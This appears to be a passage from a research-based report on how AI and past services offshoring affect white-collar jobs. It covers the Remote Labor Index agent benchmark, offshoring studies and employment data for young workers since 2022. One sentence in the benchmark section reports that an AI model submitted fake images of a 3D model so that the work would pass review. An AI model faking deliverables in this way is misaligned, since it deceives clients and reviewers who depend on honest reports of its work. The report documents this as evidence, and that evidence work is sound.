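| Remote-capable | Accountant | Mental health counsellor |
| Tied to a place | Hotel desk clerk | Construction worker who fixes steel bars |

The accountant and the construction worker are easy to place. The desk clerk has to be at the hotel, but belongs to office and administrative support, the group whose work is closest to what current AI can do in the OECD measure. The counsellor's placement is the least certain because it depends on the OECD's view that AI is still far from matching people in interpersonal understanding and responsibility. A score based on language ability would probably rate counselling as much closer to what AI can do.

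Frey and Osborne's older scores treated social tasks in general as safe, but they have since argued more narrowly that in-person work is harder to replace. A salesperson who only writes emails now competes directly with language models, which can't visit clients. But being there in person protects a job only if customers value it, and hotel guests who just want a key may be happy with a check-in screen.

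Mental health counselling suggests that remote capability alone does not predict whether AI can replace a job. Employers often advertise counselling as remote work, sessions can take place by video, and AI systems can hold a conversation. But counsellors seem harder to replace than accountants, whose clients mostly want a correct set of accounts. A counsellor's client may want to talk to another person, and the counsellor has to judge whether the client is in danger and answer for that judgment. Lund and colleagues point out that exposure scores based on lists of tasks leave out this kind of trust and relational work.

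The example of counselling therefore suggests that remote capability makes a job easier to replace, but isn't enough to predict that the job will be replaced. Counsellors' protection depends on what clients want. People can talk to a free chatbot at 3 a.m. without any employer adopting AI, just as they could use TurboTax without dismissing a tax preparer.

### Giving AI agents real projects

Exposure scores estimate what AI could do, while the Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, measures what AI agents deliver. For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects include product animations, apartment layouts and a browser game. Each comes with a written brief, any files the worker needs, and the finished work of a human professional. Half took the professional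 more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

An agent gets the brief and the files and must produce the finished work without asking questions. Three trained evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether the agent succeeded. It succeeds if its work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues chose this overall judgment over a checklist because a design can meet every listed requirement and still fall below professional standards. An agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which it succeeds.

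| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Evaluators rated 46 percent of the early deliverables as poor in quality and 36 percent as incomplete, including a video that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported that the best agent succeeded on about one project in six by July 2026. By November, the best agent succeeded on just over four projects in ten, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also gives scores of about 21 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best agent's score had risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months.

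Better models are only part of the explanation. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* notes that the mid-2026 tests also used stronger software around the models. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), describes one addition, a second agent that inspected the work like a demanding client and sent it back for corrections. Those tests allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. An agent that spent the full amount would save only $50 on a typical $200 job but could save thousands on the largest ones.

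The index also leaves out much remote work, including several of the professions most relevant here. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires talking to clients, such as tutoring, and work that requires a team, such as project management. They left out most legal work because the files contain personal information. The final 23 categories lean heavily towards design, video, audio and architecture and include no accounting, financial planning or editing, so a 41 percent automation rate is not an estimate for accountants or editors.

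At least one of these exclusions lowered AI's scores. Mazeika and colleagues dropped content writing because AI could already do many of the projects. They also cite GDPval, a separate test of shorter professional tasks, on which AI models were close to human performance in 2025 in areas such as writing and administration.

The larger difference between these projects and a job is that someone has already worked out what the client wants. Mazeika and colleagues made sure each brief contained everything a worker needed. An accountant or consultant often spends much of the day finding out what the client needs, and may discover that the client has asked for the wrong thing. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that even high scores on such tests would not mean that AI could automate whole digital professions. The tests are closer to real life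 for freelancers, since a client who accepts a logo made by AI doesn't buy one from a designer.

The index also does not test responsibility for errors. Evaluators were asked to spend no more than 20 minutes on each comparison, and nobody bears the consequences of a bad result. The brief for the apartment layouts tells the building contractor to verify all dimensions on site, so a person would still have to catch mistakes before construction. Catching mistakes can take professional skill. In one 3D modelling project, according to 新智元, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its model, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the model and checking its geometry. Automated reviewers overstated the success rates of two newer AI models by a factor of about 2.5 to 3. A firm that replaced its designers with such agents would still need people who can judge the work, but probably fewer than it employed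 to do it.

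## What services offshoring did to white-collar workers

Services offshoring means buying office and professional work from abroad that was once done at home. It is the closest thing to a completed case in which educated office workers faced a much cheaper substitute. From the mid-1990s, US firms could hire programmers and accountants in India for a fraction of American pay. The consultancy Forrester Research predicted the loss of 3.3 million US jobs between 2000 and 2015, and Deloitte Research predicted the loss of 2 million by 2008, according to *Is White the New Blue?* (Kongar and Price, 2007). The economists who measured the effects up to 2007 found little change in total employment, but large losses for the minority of workers who had to leave their occupations.

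### How much work went abroad

There was no reliable count of the jobs that moved, so economists estimated offshoring from what firms bought. The usual measure is the share of imported services in an industry's purchased inputs. Amiti and Wei (2009), in *Does Service Offshoring Lead to Job Losses?*, calculated it for each service and added up the results:

offshoring of a service = (industry's purchases of the service ÷ all its non-energy inputs) × (national imports of the service ÷ national use of the service)

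In 2000, business services made up 12 percent of the average US manufacturing industry's inputs, and the country imported 2.2 percent of the business services it used. At those rates, a manufacturer that spent $100 million on inputs would have spent $12 million on business services, including about $264,000 on imported ones, or roughly 0.3 percent of its inputs. Across five kinds of service, imports rose from 0.18 percent of inputs in 1992 to 0.29 percent in 2000. Imported materials made up 17 percent of inputs.

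The measure has two weaknesses. Nobody had data on each industry's own service imports, so Amiti and Wei applied the national import share to every industry. Greeting-card makers, which spent 45 percent of their input budget on business services, therefore appear to offshore over 20 times as much as makers of household audio and video equipment, which spent 2 percent, even if the card makers bought all their services in the United States. The measure also tracks spending on imported services rather than the amount of work moved abroad. If a $20,000 contract in India replaces $100,000 of work at home, only $20,000 is counted as offshoring.

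Crinò (2007), in *Service Offshoring and White-Collar Employment*, divided national imports of 14 kinds of service among industries according to each industry's share in 1997. He put imported services at 2.5 percent of inputs in 1997 and 5.4 percent in 2002. Amiti and Wei's figure for 1997 is 0.23 percent, so the true level is very uncertain. On both measures, though, imported services grew quickly and remained a small part of what firms bought.

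### Effects on total employment and productivity

Amiti and Wei tested whether US manufacturing industries that offshored more services between 1992 and 2000 also lost more jobs. They found no significant effect when they divided manufacturing into 96 industries, but when they divided it into 450, they found that service offshoring had reduced manufacturing employment by about 0.4 percent. They think the results differ because workers moved between related industries, whose job losses and gains cancel out when they are counted as one industry.

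Even the 0.4 percent figure is uncertain. Amiti and Wei estimated an immediate effect and a delayed one, and in three of their five versions the combined effect is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The study covers only manufacturing and ends in 2000, before much of the growth in offshoring to India.

The study also counts all manufacturing workers together, which is a more serious problem for judging the effect on professionals. In a published comment, Feenstra (2009) pointed out that this could hide losses among lower-paid office staff. During the 1990s, non-production workers in US manufacturing became better paid but less numerous relative to production workers, as would be expected if firms had sent back-office jobs abroad and kept their better-paid managers and engineers. Feenstra called the pattern a possible "smoking gun", but he also said that growing service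 industries could have caused it by drawing skilled people out of manufacturing.

Kongar and Price found a similar pattern outside manufacturing. Between 1995 and 2000, women lost clerical service jobs that firms could move abroad, while both men and women gained non-clerical jobs that firms could also move. But Kongar and Price did not measure offshoring directly, and office software could have eliminated the same clerical jobs.

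Offshoring may also have made the remaining workers more productive. *Service Offshoring and Productivity* (Amiti and Wei, 2006) attributes about 11 percent of the growth in US manufacturing labour productivity between 1992 and 2000 to imported services. Productivity grew by about 4 percent a year, so offshoring's share was over 0.4 percentage points annually. This is surprisingly large for an increase in imports equal to about a tenth of a percent of inputs. More productive industries might have offshored more, so Amiti and Wei also predicted each industry's offshoring from the spread of the internet in the supplying countries and the industry's initial reliance on services, and the result held. But the internet was spreading in the United States too, and industries that relied heavily on services may have gained from that directly rather than through offshoring.

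### Which occupations gained and lost

Crinò separated the workers whom Amiti and Wei had counted together, using employment and wage data from 1997 to 2002 for 58 white-collar occupations in 144 industries, nine of them in services. He estimated how employers' demand for each occupation changed as their industry imported more services. He then calculated what employment would have been in 2002 if service offshoring had stayed at its 1997 level.

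By this estimate, offshoring raised employment by 2 percent in high-skilled white-collar occupations, those in which the average worker has at least a bachelor's degree. It lowered employment by 0.1 percent in medium-skilled occupations and 0.4 percent in low-skilled ones. Given the number of workers in each group, these percentages imply a net loss of at most a few tens of thousands of jobs. White-collar employment in the sample fell by 1.4 million over the same years, so almost all the decline must have had other causes. Crinò mentions higher oil prices, a stronger dollar and the uncertainty after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

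The effects of offshoring differed more clearly between occupations than between skill groups. Crinò labelled an occupation "tradeable" if its work was routine, didn't require face-to-face contact and was easy to transmit. Offshoring reduced demand for all 13 of these occupations, including some that require a degree. In his preliminary estimates, the effect was about six times as large for programmers as for accountants. Demand rose for many complex occupations that he considered hard to trade, such as lawyers and management analysts.

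| Occupation | Estimated effect of service offshoring | Total change in jobs, 1997–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | Negative | −25.6% |
| Accountants and auditors | Negative | −3.7% |
| Financial clerks | Negative | +6.0% |
| Lawyers | Positive | +16.0% |
| Financial managers | Positive | −13.2% |
| Computer hardware engineers | Positive | −78.6% |

The table of Crinò's results shows that total job losses are a poor guide to which occupations offshoring hurt. Most hardware engineering jobs disappeared in a period when, by his estimate, offshoring increased demand for hardware engineers.

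These results fit Blinder's claim that education alone doesn't protect a job from foreign competition. They don't show whether jobs are vulnerable because they can be done remotely or because they are routine, since Crinò counted an occupation as tradeable only if both were true. Programmers and accountants met that definition only because Crinò judged their work to be routine, which many of them would dispute.

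### What happened to the workers

A small change in an occupation's employment can hide large losses for the people who leave it. Runjuan Liu and Daniel Trefler studied individual workers in two papers and reached very different conclusions.

In *Much Ado About Nothing*, Liu and Trefler (2008) used data from the Current Population Survey, a US household survey that interviews many of the same people in March of two consecutive years. They matched 158,291 workers across the two interviews and linked their occupations and industries to US trade in services with China and India, including both imports and exports. About 24 percent of the workers were in occupations exposed to this trade.

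The net effect was positive but tiny. Liu and Trefler considered what would happen if all of this trade grew for nine years as fast as trade in business, professional and technical services had been growing. Exposed workers would change occupation 2 percent less often, spend 0.1 percent less time unemployed and earn 1.5 percent more.

They later replaced these conclusions. Liu and Trefler (2017), in *A Sorted Tale of Globalization*, again used matched survey data, now for 1996 to 2007, but separated workers who moved to a lower-paying occupation from those who moved to a higher-paying one. An accountant who becomes a bookkeeper and a bookkeeper who becomes an accountant have both changed occupation, so a simple count of changes treats a setback and a promotion as the same event. Over ten years, they found, rising service imports from China and India had these effects:

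- Moves to lower-paying occupations increased by 16 percent.
- The share of workers becoming unemployed rose by almost one percentage point, which could have raised white-collar unemployment from 3.0 to 3.9 percent.
- Earnings fell by 2.3 percent for workers who stayed in their occupation, by 15 percent for those who moved down and by 43 percent for those who became unemployed.

Exports of services no longer had a significant effect, so they did not offset these losses. The losses were concentrated among the few people who moved down or lost their jobs, so average earnings across all workers fell by only 2.3 percent.

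The 15 percent figure is less certain than it looks, because people who move down may differ from those who stay in ways the survey doesn't record. In a draft of the same paper, Liu and Trefler (2011) found a loss of about 14 percent when they assumed no such differences, but no statistically significant loss when they allowed for them. In the 2017 version, the two approaches gave similar results. The survey also follows each person for only a year, so it can't show whether displaced workers recovered later. Liu and Trefler cite Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, who found long-term earnings losses of up to 25 percent among displaced workers generally.

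### Why the mass losses did not appear

The data in these studies end before 2015, so none of the studies directly tests Forrester's prediction. But they cover the years when public alarm was greatest, and they found no losses close to that size.

The simplest reason is that firms imported few services. Between 1996 and 2005, US purchases of services from unaffiliated firms in China and India grew by only about 2 percent a year, according to Liu and Trefler's first paper. Purchases of computer and information services grew by almost 50 percent a year, but spending on telecommunications, the largest category, fell. Amiti and Wei's *Fear of Service Outsourcing* points out that the United States also sold more services abroad than it bought.

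Offshoring also lowered costs, which allowed some firms to take on work they could not otherwise afford. Crinò repeats an example from the economist Jagdish Bhagwati and colleagues. Information Management Consultants, a Virginia company, wanted to write software to help biotechnology firms use human genome research. The project looked too expensive to do entirely in the United States, but became viable once an Indian subsidiary did most of the coding. The company ended up with six engineers in the United States for every one in India. This example shows how sending work abroad can create jobs at home, though not how common this was.

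Many displaced workers also found other occupations that suited them reasonably well, which economists call sorting. In Liu and Trefler's 2011 draft, workers who moved down went to occupations that paid similar people about 22 percent less than their old ones, but their own pay fell by only about 14 percent. They may have been earning less than others in their old occupation, or had skills worth more in the new one. Sorting limits the damage only if there are other jobs to move to.

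### How offshoring can raise the wages of the workers it replaces

*Trading Tasks* (Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg, 2006) showed in a mathematical model how offshoring can benefit the group of workers whose tasks go abroad. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg called this the productivity effect.

In the model, making a product takes many tasks, each of which needs the same amount of labour when done at home. Some tasks are harder to do from a distance, so they take more foreign labour. Firms send tasks abroad in order of difficulty until the next one would cost the same in either place:

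w = β × t(I) × w*

Here w is the home wage, w* is the foreign wage, and t(I) is the difficulty of moving the last task sent abroad. The general cost of offshoring, β, falls as communication improves.

Suppose a firm has 100 tasks that cost $10 each at home. The easiest to offshore costs $2 abroad, and the cost rises evenly to $10 for the thirtieth. The firm sends those 30 abroad for a total of $180 and does the other 70 at home for $700. Better communication then cuts all offshoring costs by 10 percent.

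1. The firm saves $18 on the 30 tasks that were already abroad. No additional worker loses a task because of this saving.
2. About four more tasks become slightly cheaper abroad and move there. They save the firm less than $2 in total, because their costs at home and abroad are almost the same.
3. The firm's costs fall as if its home workers had become more productive. Competition makes firms lower prices or expand, and they need more people for the tasks that remain at home.
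4. The workers who did the four tasks look for other work, which pushes wages down.

The effect on the wages of the group as a whole depends on how the savings compare with two possible losses:

change in wage = productivity effect − loss from lower product prices − loss from displaced workers seeking other tasks

The price loss arises when offshoring increases the supply of a product so much that its price falls. If cheap foreign coding led to a glut of software, American programmers' pay could fall even if they had become more productive. In a small country that produces two goods and takes world prices as given, both losses disappear and wages must rise. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg apply the same reasoning to high-skilled workers whose tasks go abroad. They use the small country to isolate the productivity effect and do not present it as a realistic description of the offshoring boom.

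In the model, if a country produces only one good, moving the first tasks abroad always lowers the wages of the workers who used to do them, because firms have no tasks already abroad on which to save. Later reductions in offshoring costs can raise wages, and may eventually leave workers better off than they would be without any offshoring. If imported services made up only 0.3 percent of manufacturers' inputs in 2000, the United States was probably still near the start of this process, where the productivity effect is weakest. The model shows that offshoring could have helped American office workers, but not that it did. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg wrote that trade data were not good enough to measure the three effects.

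The model also assumes that everyone who loses a task finds another at the going wage, and that workers with the same level of skill are interchangeable. Kohler and Wrona (2010), in *Offshoring Tasks, yet Creating Jobs?*, allowed for unemployment and found that cost savings can create more jobs than offshoring destroys, though employment may fall at one stage of offshoring and rise at another. Even then, the new jobs may go to different people, and a rise in average pay for programmers doesn't help a programmer who has become a sales clerk.

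### How far the comparison with AI holds

The same model can apply to AI if AI is treated as a new kind of foreign worker. An employer hands over the tasks that are cheapest to move and keeps people for the rest. As AI improves, the employer saves more on the tasks it has already handed over and hands over others. But AI differs from an office in Bangalore in ways that change the likely size of the losses and who would suffer them.

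Offshore workers and AI can both be much cheaper than an American professional, but the savings may go to different people. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg compare offshoring with immigration. In their model, immigrants earn the same wage as local workers, so easier immigration benefits the immigrants and saves employers nothing. Cheaper offshoring saves employers money, which is why it can increase demand for workers at home. AI will have a similar effect if AI companies compete on price. If one company can charge almost as much as the wage of the worker its AI replaces, it will keep most of the savings, and its customers will have little reason to expand.

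Only so many foreign professionals have the right training and language skills, and their wages tend to rise as more employers compete for them. Developers can run many copies of an AI system if they have enough computing power. Liu and Trefler's theory assumes that firms can hire any amount of foreign labour at a fixed wage, which is closer to the truth for AI than for professionals in India.

AI is also easier to use than offshoring for small tasks. An employer who sends work abroad has to find a supplier, agree on a contract and organise the exchange of files, which is worthwhile only for fairly large amounts of work. An analyst can give an AI system a ten-minute task between meetings, so AI can take over parts of jobs that employers could never offshore because the worker had to be in the office. But an AI system cannot take responsibility for the work, as a foreign accountant can.

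The speed of change is harder to compare, because Crinò's import figures measure what firms bought, while the Remote Labor Index measures only what AI can do. Crinò's measure of imported services took five years to double, and the best AI agent's score on the index rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. If firms adopt AI slowly, workers may have as much time to adjust as they did with offshoring. But if the displacement that Liu and Trefler found over ten years happened in two, many more people would be looking for new jobs at the same time.

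Given these differences, AI will plausibly displace at least as many people as offshoring did from work that firms could already send abroad, such as routine programming and bookkeeping. This assumes that firms adopt AI at least as widely as they adopted offshoring, and that its errors don't cost more than it saves. Net job losses may not follow the same pattern, because larger savings could also lead firms to expand more, as happened at the company in Virginia. AI could therefore displace more people than offshoring did and still leave total employment higher.

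Offshoring is a poor guide to which workers will be safe from AI, because AI keeps gaining new abilities. In Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg's model, the cost of offshoring falls, but the ranking of tasks by how hard they are to offshore stays the same. A task that requires meeting the client remains harder to send abroad than data entry, however cheap telephone calls become. A new AI system can change which tasks are hardest to automate by doing well what its predecessor did badly, such as drafting a legal argument.

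The model also depends on some tasks always being cheaper to do in the home country, because cost savings increase demand for workers there only if employers still have work for them. Offshoring left a lot of such work, much of it in complex office jobs. Crinò found that offshoring increased demand for management analysts, for example, but the ILO's combined measure ranks their business and financial group among the most exposed to AI. A programmer who lost work to India in 2002 could move into consulting and avoid that competition, but AI may compete for the consulting work too.

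## Who has lost work since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so economists now have more than three years of employment records to study. In the United States, total employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has not clearly fallen. But fewer young people work in those occupations, mainly because employers have hired fewer of them. Economists disagree about how large this decline is, which young people it has affected and how much of it AI caused.

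### Young workers on US payrolls

The most widely discussed evidence comes from ADP, which processes pay for more than 26 million workers at US employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of these employers, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*.

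Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The study's main figure combines the two changes:

shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19 percent

Exposed occupations employ 19 percent fewer young people than they would if they had grown as fast as other occupations. The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Only about half of the current gap comes from lost jobs, and the rest comes from growth that the exposed occupations missed.

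Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent. Total employment grew by 6 percent across all occupations and by 4 percent in the most exposed group. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their losses hardly affect these totals.

The gap in young workers' employment between the most and least exposed occupations opened because employers became less likely to hire young applicants into exposed jobs. Young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, and this decline was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.

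Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask its AI model, Claude, to do. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, but showed no such pattern where people mostly use it for help with their own work. This is some of the best evidence that AI contributed to the decline, since higher interest rates or a general hiring slump would not obviously hit the same occupations.

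Other results make the 19 percent figure less certain. When the analysis compares only the most and least exposed groups, the gap is 18 percentage points, and it shrinks to 9 points after controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation. The smaller estimate is better if graduates fared badly for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI is good at what colleges teach, the control removes part of AI's effect.

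The pandemic also distorted the comparison. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others up to mid-2020, when office workers, unlike waiters, could work from home, and have lost about 30 points since. The first 13 points of that decline reversed the earlier gain. The remaining 17 took exposed occupations below their position in 2018 and 2019, and the decline continued long after the pandemic boom had reversed.

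ADP's clients may not represent the whole economy either. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13 points in the ADP data but about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differ mainly in education, health and public administration. The ADP data are therefore more reliable for the industries where many remote-capable professionals work than for young Americans in general.

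A second set of records, US government data that link employers to their employees, supports the general pattern. Using these data, Tucker found in *You’re (not) Hired* (2026) that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the most exposed combinations of industry and state in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, mainly because employers hired less. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, summarizing their own work in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), cautioned that no single study is definitive and that their data cannot establish how much of the gap AI caused.

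### An exposure score that rises with each generation of AI

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, rated the same work at four stages of AI: machine learning before ChatGPT, chatbots, reasoning models and agents. They date the widespread use of chatbots at work to March 2023, of reasoning models to January 2025 and of agents to January 2026. The score takes four steps to build:

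1. A language model splits each task in O*NET into three to six smaller ones. Preparing a tax return becomes gathering the documents, computing taxable income, entering the data, reviewing the return, talking to the client and authorising the filing.
2. Three AI models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, rate every subtask at every stage. They estimate how much time AI could save, whether AI could finish the subtask to a professional standard alone, and whether a person keeps an advantage because the work needs physical presence, trust, legal authority or expert judgment.
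3. The ratings for the subtasks, weighted by the time each one takes, give three percentages for the whole task, which the score averages.
4. An occupation's score is the average for its tasks, giving more weight to those that more of its workers perform.

The formula in the third step is:

exposure = [time saved + share AI can finish alone + (100 − share where people keep an advantage)] ÷ 3

If AI could save 60 percent of the time on a task and finish 50 percent of it alone, and people kept an advantage in 20 percent, the task would score (60 + 50 + (100 − 20)) ÷ 3, or about 63.

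The average occupation's score rose from 12 before ChatGPT to 45 with agents. It rose by 65 points for computer programmers and 9 for dishwashers. Dominski and colleagues compared occupations by this increase rather than by the final score, partly because the increase better predicts which workers say they use AI.

They then used the Current Population Survey, a household survey, to compare the first half of 2023 with the first half of 2026. For each 12-point increase in an occupation's exposure (one standard deviation, or roughly the difference between the average office job and the average computing job), the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 percent relative to occupations with similar workforces. The numbers of workers aged 30 to 49 and 50 to 64 did not change significantly. Total employment fell by an estimated 2 percent, which is too small to distinguish from zero and about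 what the loss of young workers alone would produce.

The two studies find losses of similar size, although they use different age groups and controls. The 8 percent figure is for a difference in exposure of one standard deviation, and the most and least exposed quarters of occupations are about 2.6 standard deviations apart. This implies that employment of young workers in the most exposed quarter fell by about a fifth relative to the least exposed, close to the 19 percent in the payroll study.

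As a placebo test, Dominski and colleagues checked whether their method found an effect before ChatGPT was released, when there should have been none. They related the same increases in exposure to employment changes between 2018–19 and 2021–22. The estimated effect for workers under 30 was a 0.7 percent fall in employment, well within the margin of error. The occupations that generative AI would later affect were therefore not already losing young workers over that period as a whole. The test cannot rule out another change after 2022 that affected the same occupations, such as the end of the pandemic hiring boom in office work. However, the post-2022 result held when they compared occupations only with others in the same broad group, and when they excluded computing jobs.

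Most of the decline is recent. Three-year comparisons ending in 2025 show a loss of 3 to 5 percent per standard deviation, and only those ending in the first half of 2026 show a loss of 8 percent. AI agents came into wide use in those months, but two quarters of data are not enough to attribute the larger loss to them.

### Clerks more than programmers

The decline in the household survey is concentrated among young people without a college degree, whose number fell by about 10 percent per standard deviation. The estimate for young graduates is a fall of about 3 percent, but the margin of error includes both no loss and a loss as large as that of non-graduates.

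Office and administrative support accounts for 42 percent of the overall estimate for workers under 30 but employs only 13 percent of them. Customer service representatives made up 35 percent of the young workers lost from the most exposed quarter of occupations. Computing and mathematical jobs, whose exposure increased the most, account for only 2 percent of the estimate.

Only part of the estimate reflects losses in exposed jobs. About two-fifths comes from occupations with below-average increases in exposure, such as nursing, where the number of young workers held steady or grew. An ageing population needs more nurses anyway, so part of the measured gap may have little to do with AI.

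A Goldman Sachs analysis also highlights customer service, with call-centre employment 39 percent below normal in the United States and 33 percent below in Canada, according to Digi.no's *KI rammer skjevt* (2026), a Norwegian opinion article.

Using payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that in occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, jobs exposed to AI lost young workers while the least exposed jobs gained them. The gap extended to workers up to age 30. In occupations where more than 70 percent have degrees, employment of young workers fell in both more and less exposed jobs. AI could have caused that decline too, since even the less exposed graduate jobs involve a lot of reading and writing, but so could anything else that reduced demand for graduates.

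These results fit poorly with the hypothesis that remote-capable jobs are lost first. Programming can be done remotely as easily as any office job, yet programmers account for little of the decline in the household survey. Customer service follows scripts, which fits Levy and Murnane's rival hypothesis. The payroll study, however, lists software development among the occupations where employment of young workers fell substantially, and it covers far more young workers in each occupation than the household survey does.

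### Graduates looking for a first job

Public concern has centred on new graduates, whose unemployment has clearly risen. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, put their unemployment rate at 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. In June it was 5.7 percent, compared with 4.1 percent for all workers, according to Federal Reserve figures in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). But Raderman, writing for the think tank Employ America, points out that recent graduates have generally had higher unemployment than the rest of the labour force since late 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released.

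Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a jump in unemployment in the summer of 2026, because that year's graduating class could be the first to enter the job market after AI had become common at work. They used the same household survey as Dominski and colleagues and studied people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who were no longer in school. Unemployment in this group is always nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August, so they compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. They found no spike, and no significant increase relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees.

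The official unemployment rate leaves out people who want a job but have not searched in the past four weeks. Fairlie and Wu added these "sidelined unemployed", which raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but the adjusted rate still did not increase significantly in 2026.

In *Graduating Into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) scored college majors by the AI exposure of the jobs that people with each major usually took soon after graduating. They reported that for graduates with the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. Smith (2026), writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, also concluded that AI has reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people.

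### Evidence from Europe

Nordic governments keep registers of nearly every job, so studies there depend much less on who answers a survey or which firms use a payroll company. Dominski and colleagues cite three papers based on register data (Kauhanen and Rouvinen; Facius and Iacono; Hernæs and Kostøl) as showing that AI has had little effect on young workers. Forskning.no's *KI fortrenger ikke unge jobbsøkere* (August 2026) reported that AI did not seem to be displacing young workers early in their careers so far, but might later.

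Danish data show which firms use AI. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) links an official survey of firms' technology to monthly records of every wage payment. It measures how employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 changed relative to each firm's earlier trend, and compares that change with the change at firms that had not adopted AI. By this measure, employment at the adopters was 6 percent lower after two years and 11 percent lower by late 2025. The entire gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees, which hired less but did not lay off more people. In these firms, employment was 25 percent below trend in AI-exposed occupations and 7 percent below trend in other occupations.

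This study comes closer to measuring displacement than anything based on exposure scores. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and a firm that expects weak sales may both buy AI tools and stop hiring for that reason. The effects were too small to show up in total Danish employment because the shrinking firms employ few people.

Other European results resemble the American ones. Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that permanent hires of young people in France have fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but that total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), from Germany's ifo Institute, reports that employment has fallen among people starting their careers in exposed occupations but is stable overall.

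### Why the studies disagree

The studies measure different things, and most of their findings can be true together.

| Study | Data | People | Outcome | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US payrolls | Aged 22–25 | Employment in exposed jobs | 19% shortfall |
| Dominski and colleagues | US household survey | Under 30 | Employment in exposed jobs | About 8% lower per standard deviation |
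| Fairlie and Wu | US household survey | Graduates aged 22–25 | Unemployment | No significant rise |
| Bonin and colleagues | Danish registers | Staff of firms that adopted AI | Firm's employment | 11% behind non-adopters |

Whether a study finds lost work depends most on which outcome it measures. If a graduate who would once have become a junior analyst takes a hotel job instead, employment in the exposed occupation is lower than it would have been, but unemployment is unchanged. Orr and colleagues found lower earnings, which suggests that some graduates have made such moves. These moves are probably not very common, because the share of recent graduates in jobs that do not require a degree has risen only slightly in three years, according to EPI's *Class of 2026*.

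Fairlie and Wu also studied all young graduates, including teachers and nurses, whose occupations AI has affected less. One of their comparison groups was young people without degrees, who lost the most in Dominski and colleagues' results. If AI hurt both groups, comparing them would hide some of the damage. And because they compared 2026 with the previous four years, a gradual decline would already have affected some of the earlier summers.

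The Nordic results are harder to reconcile with the American ones. One possible explanation, from the Danish study, is that losses at a minority of firms may not show up in national figures. Timing may be another, since the American decline was much smaller in comparisons that ended in 2025. Part of the American decline may also be due to something specific to the United States, such as its unusually large pandemic hiring boom in technology.

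### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21 percent of all announced cuts, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). That was 160 percent more than in the same months of 2025. Employers have attributed 214,218 cuts to AI since 2023.

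Employers choose which reason to give, and AI can sound better to investors than falling sales. Fairlie and Wu quote the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who argues that AI has been a convenient scapegoat for downsizing. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Challenger and the labour data company Lightcast say an employer's plan must specify the work that AI changes. The monthly numbers also depend on a few large announcements. AI's share of announced cuts rose from under 3 percent in October 2026 to 28 percent in November.

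Some of the cuts do not involve office work. Consumer goods makers and insurers had begun to cite AI, according to Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). In November, Procter & Gamble announced plans to use automation to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Product supply includes factories and warehouses, where many jobs are not remote-capable. Insurers, whose work is closer to the professional work at issue here, announced 13,921 cuts through November, more than twice as many as a year earlier (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026).

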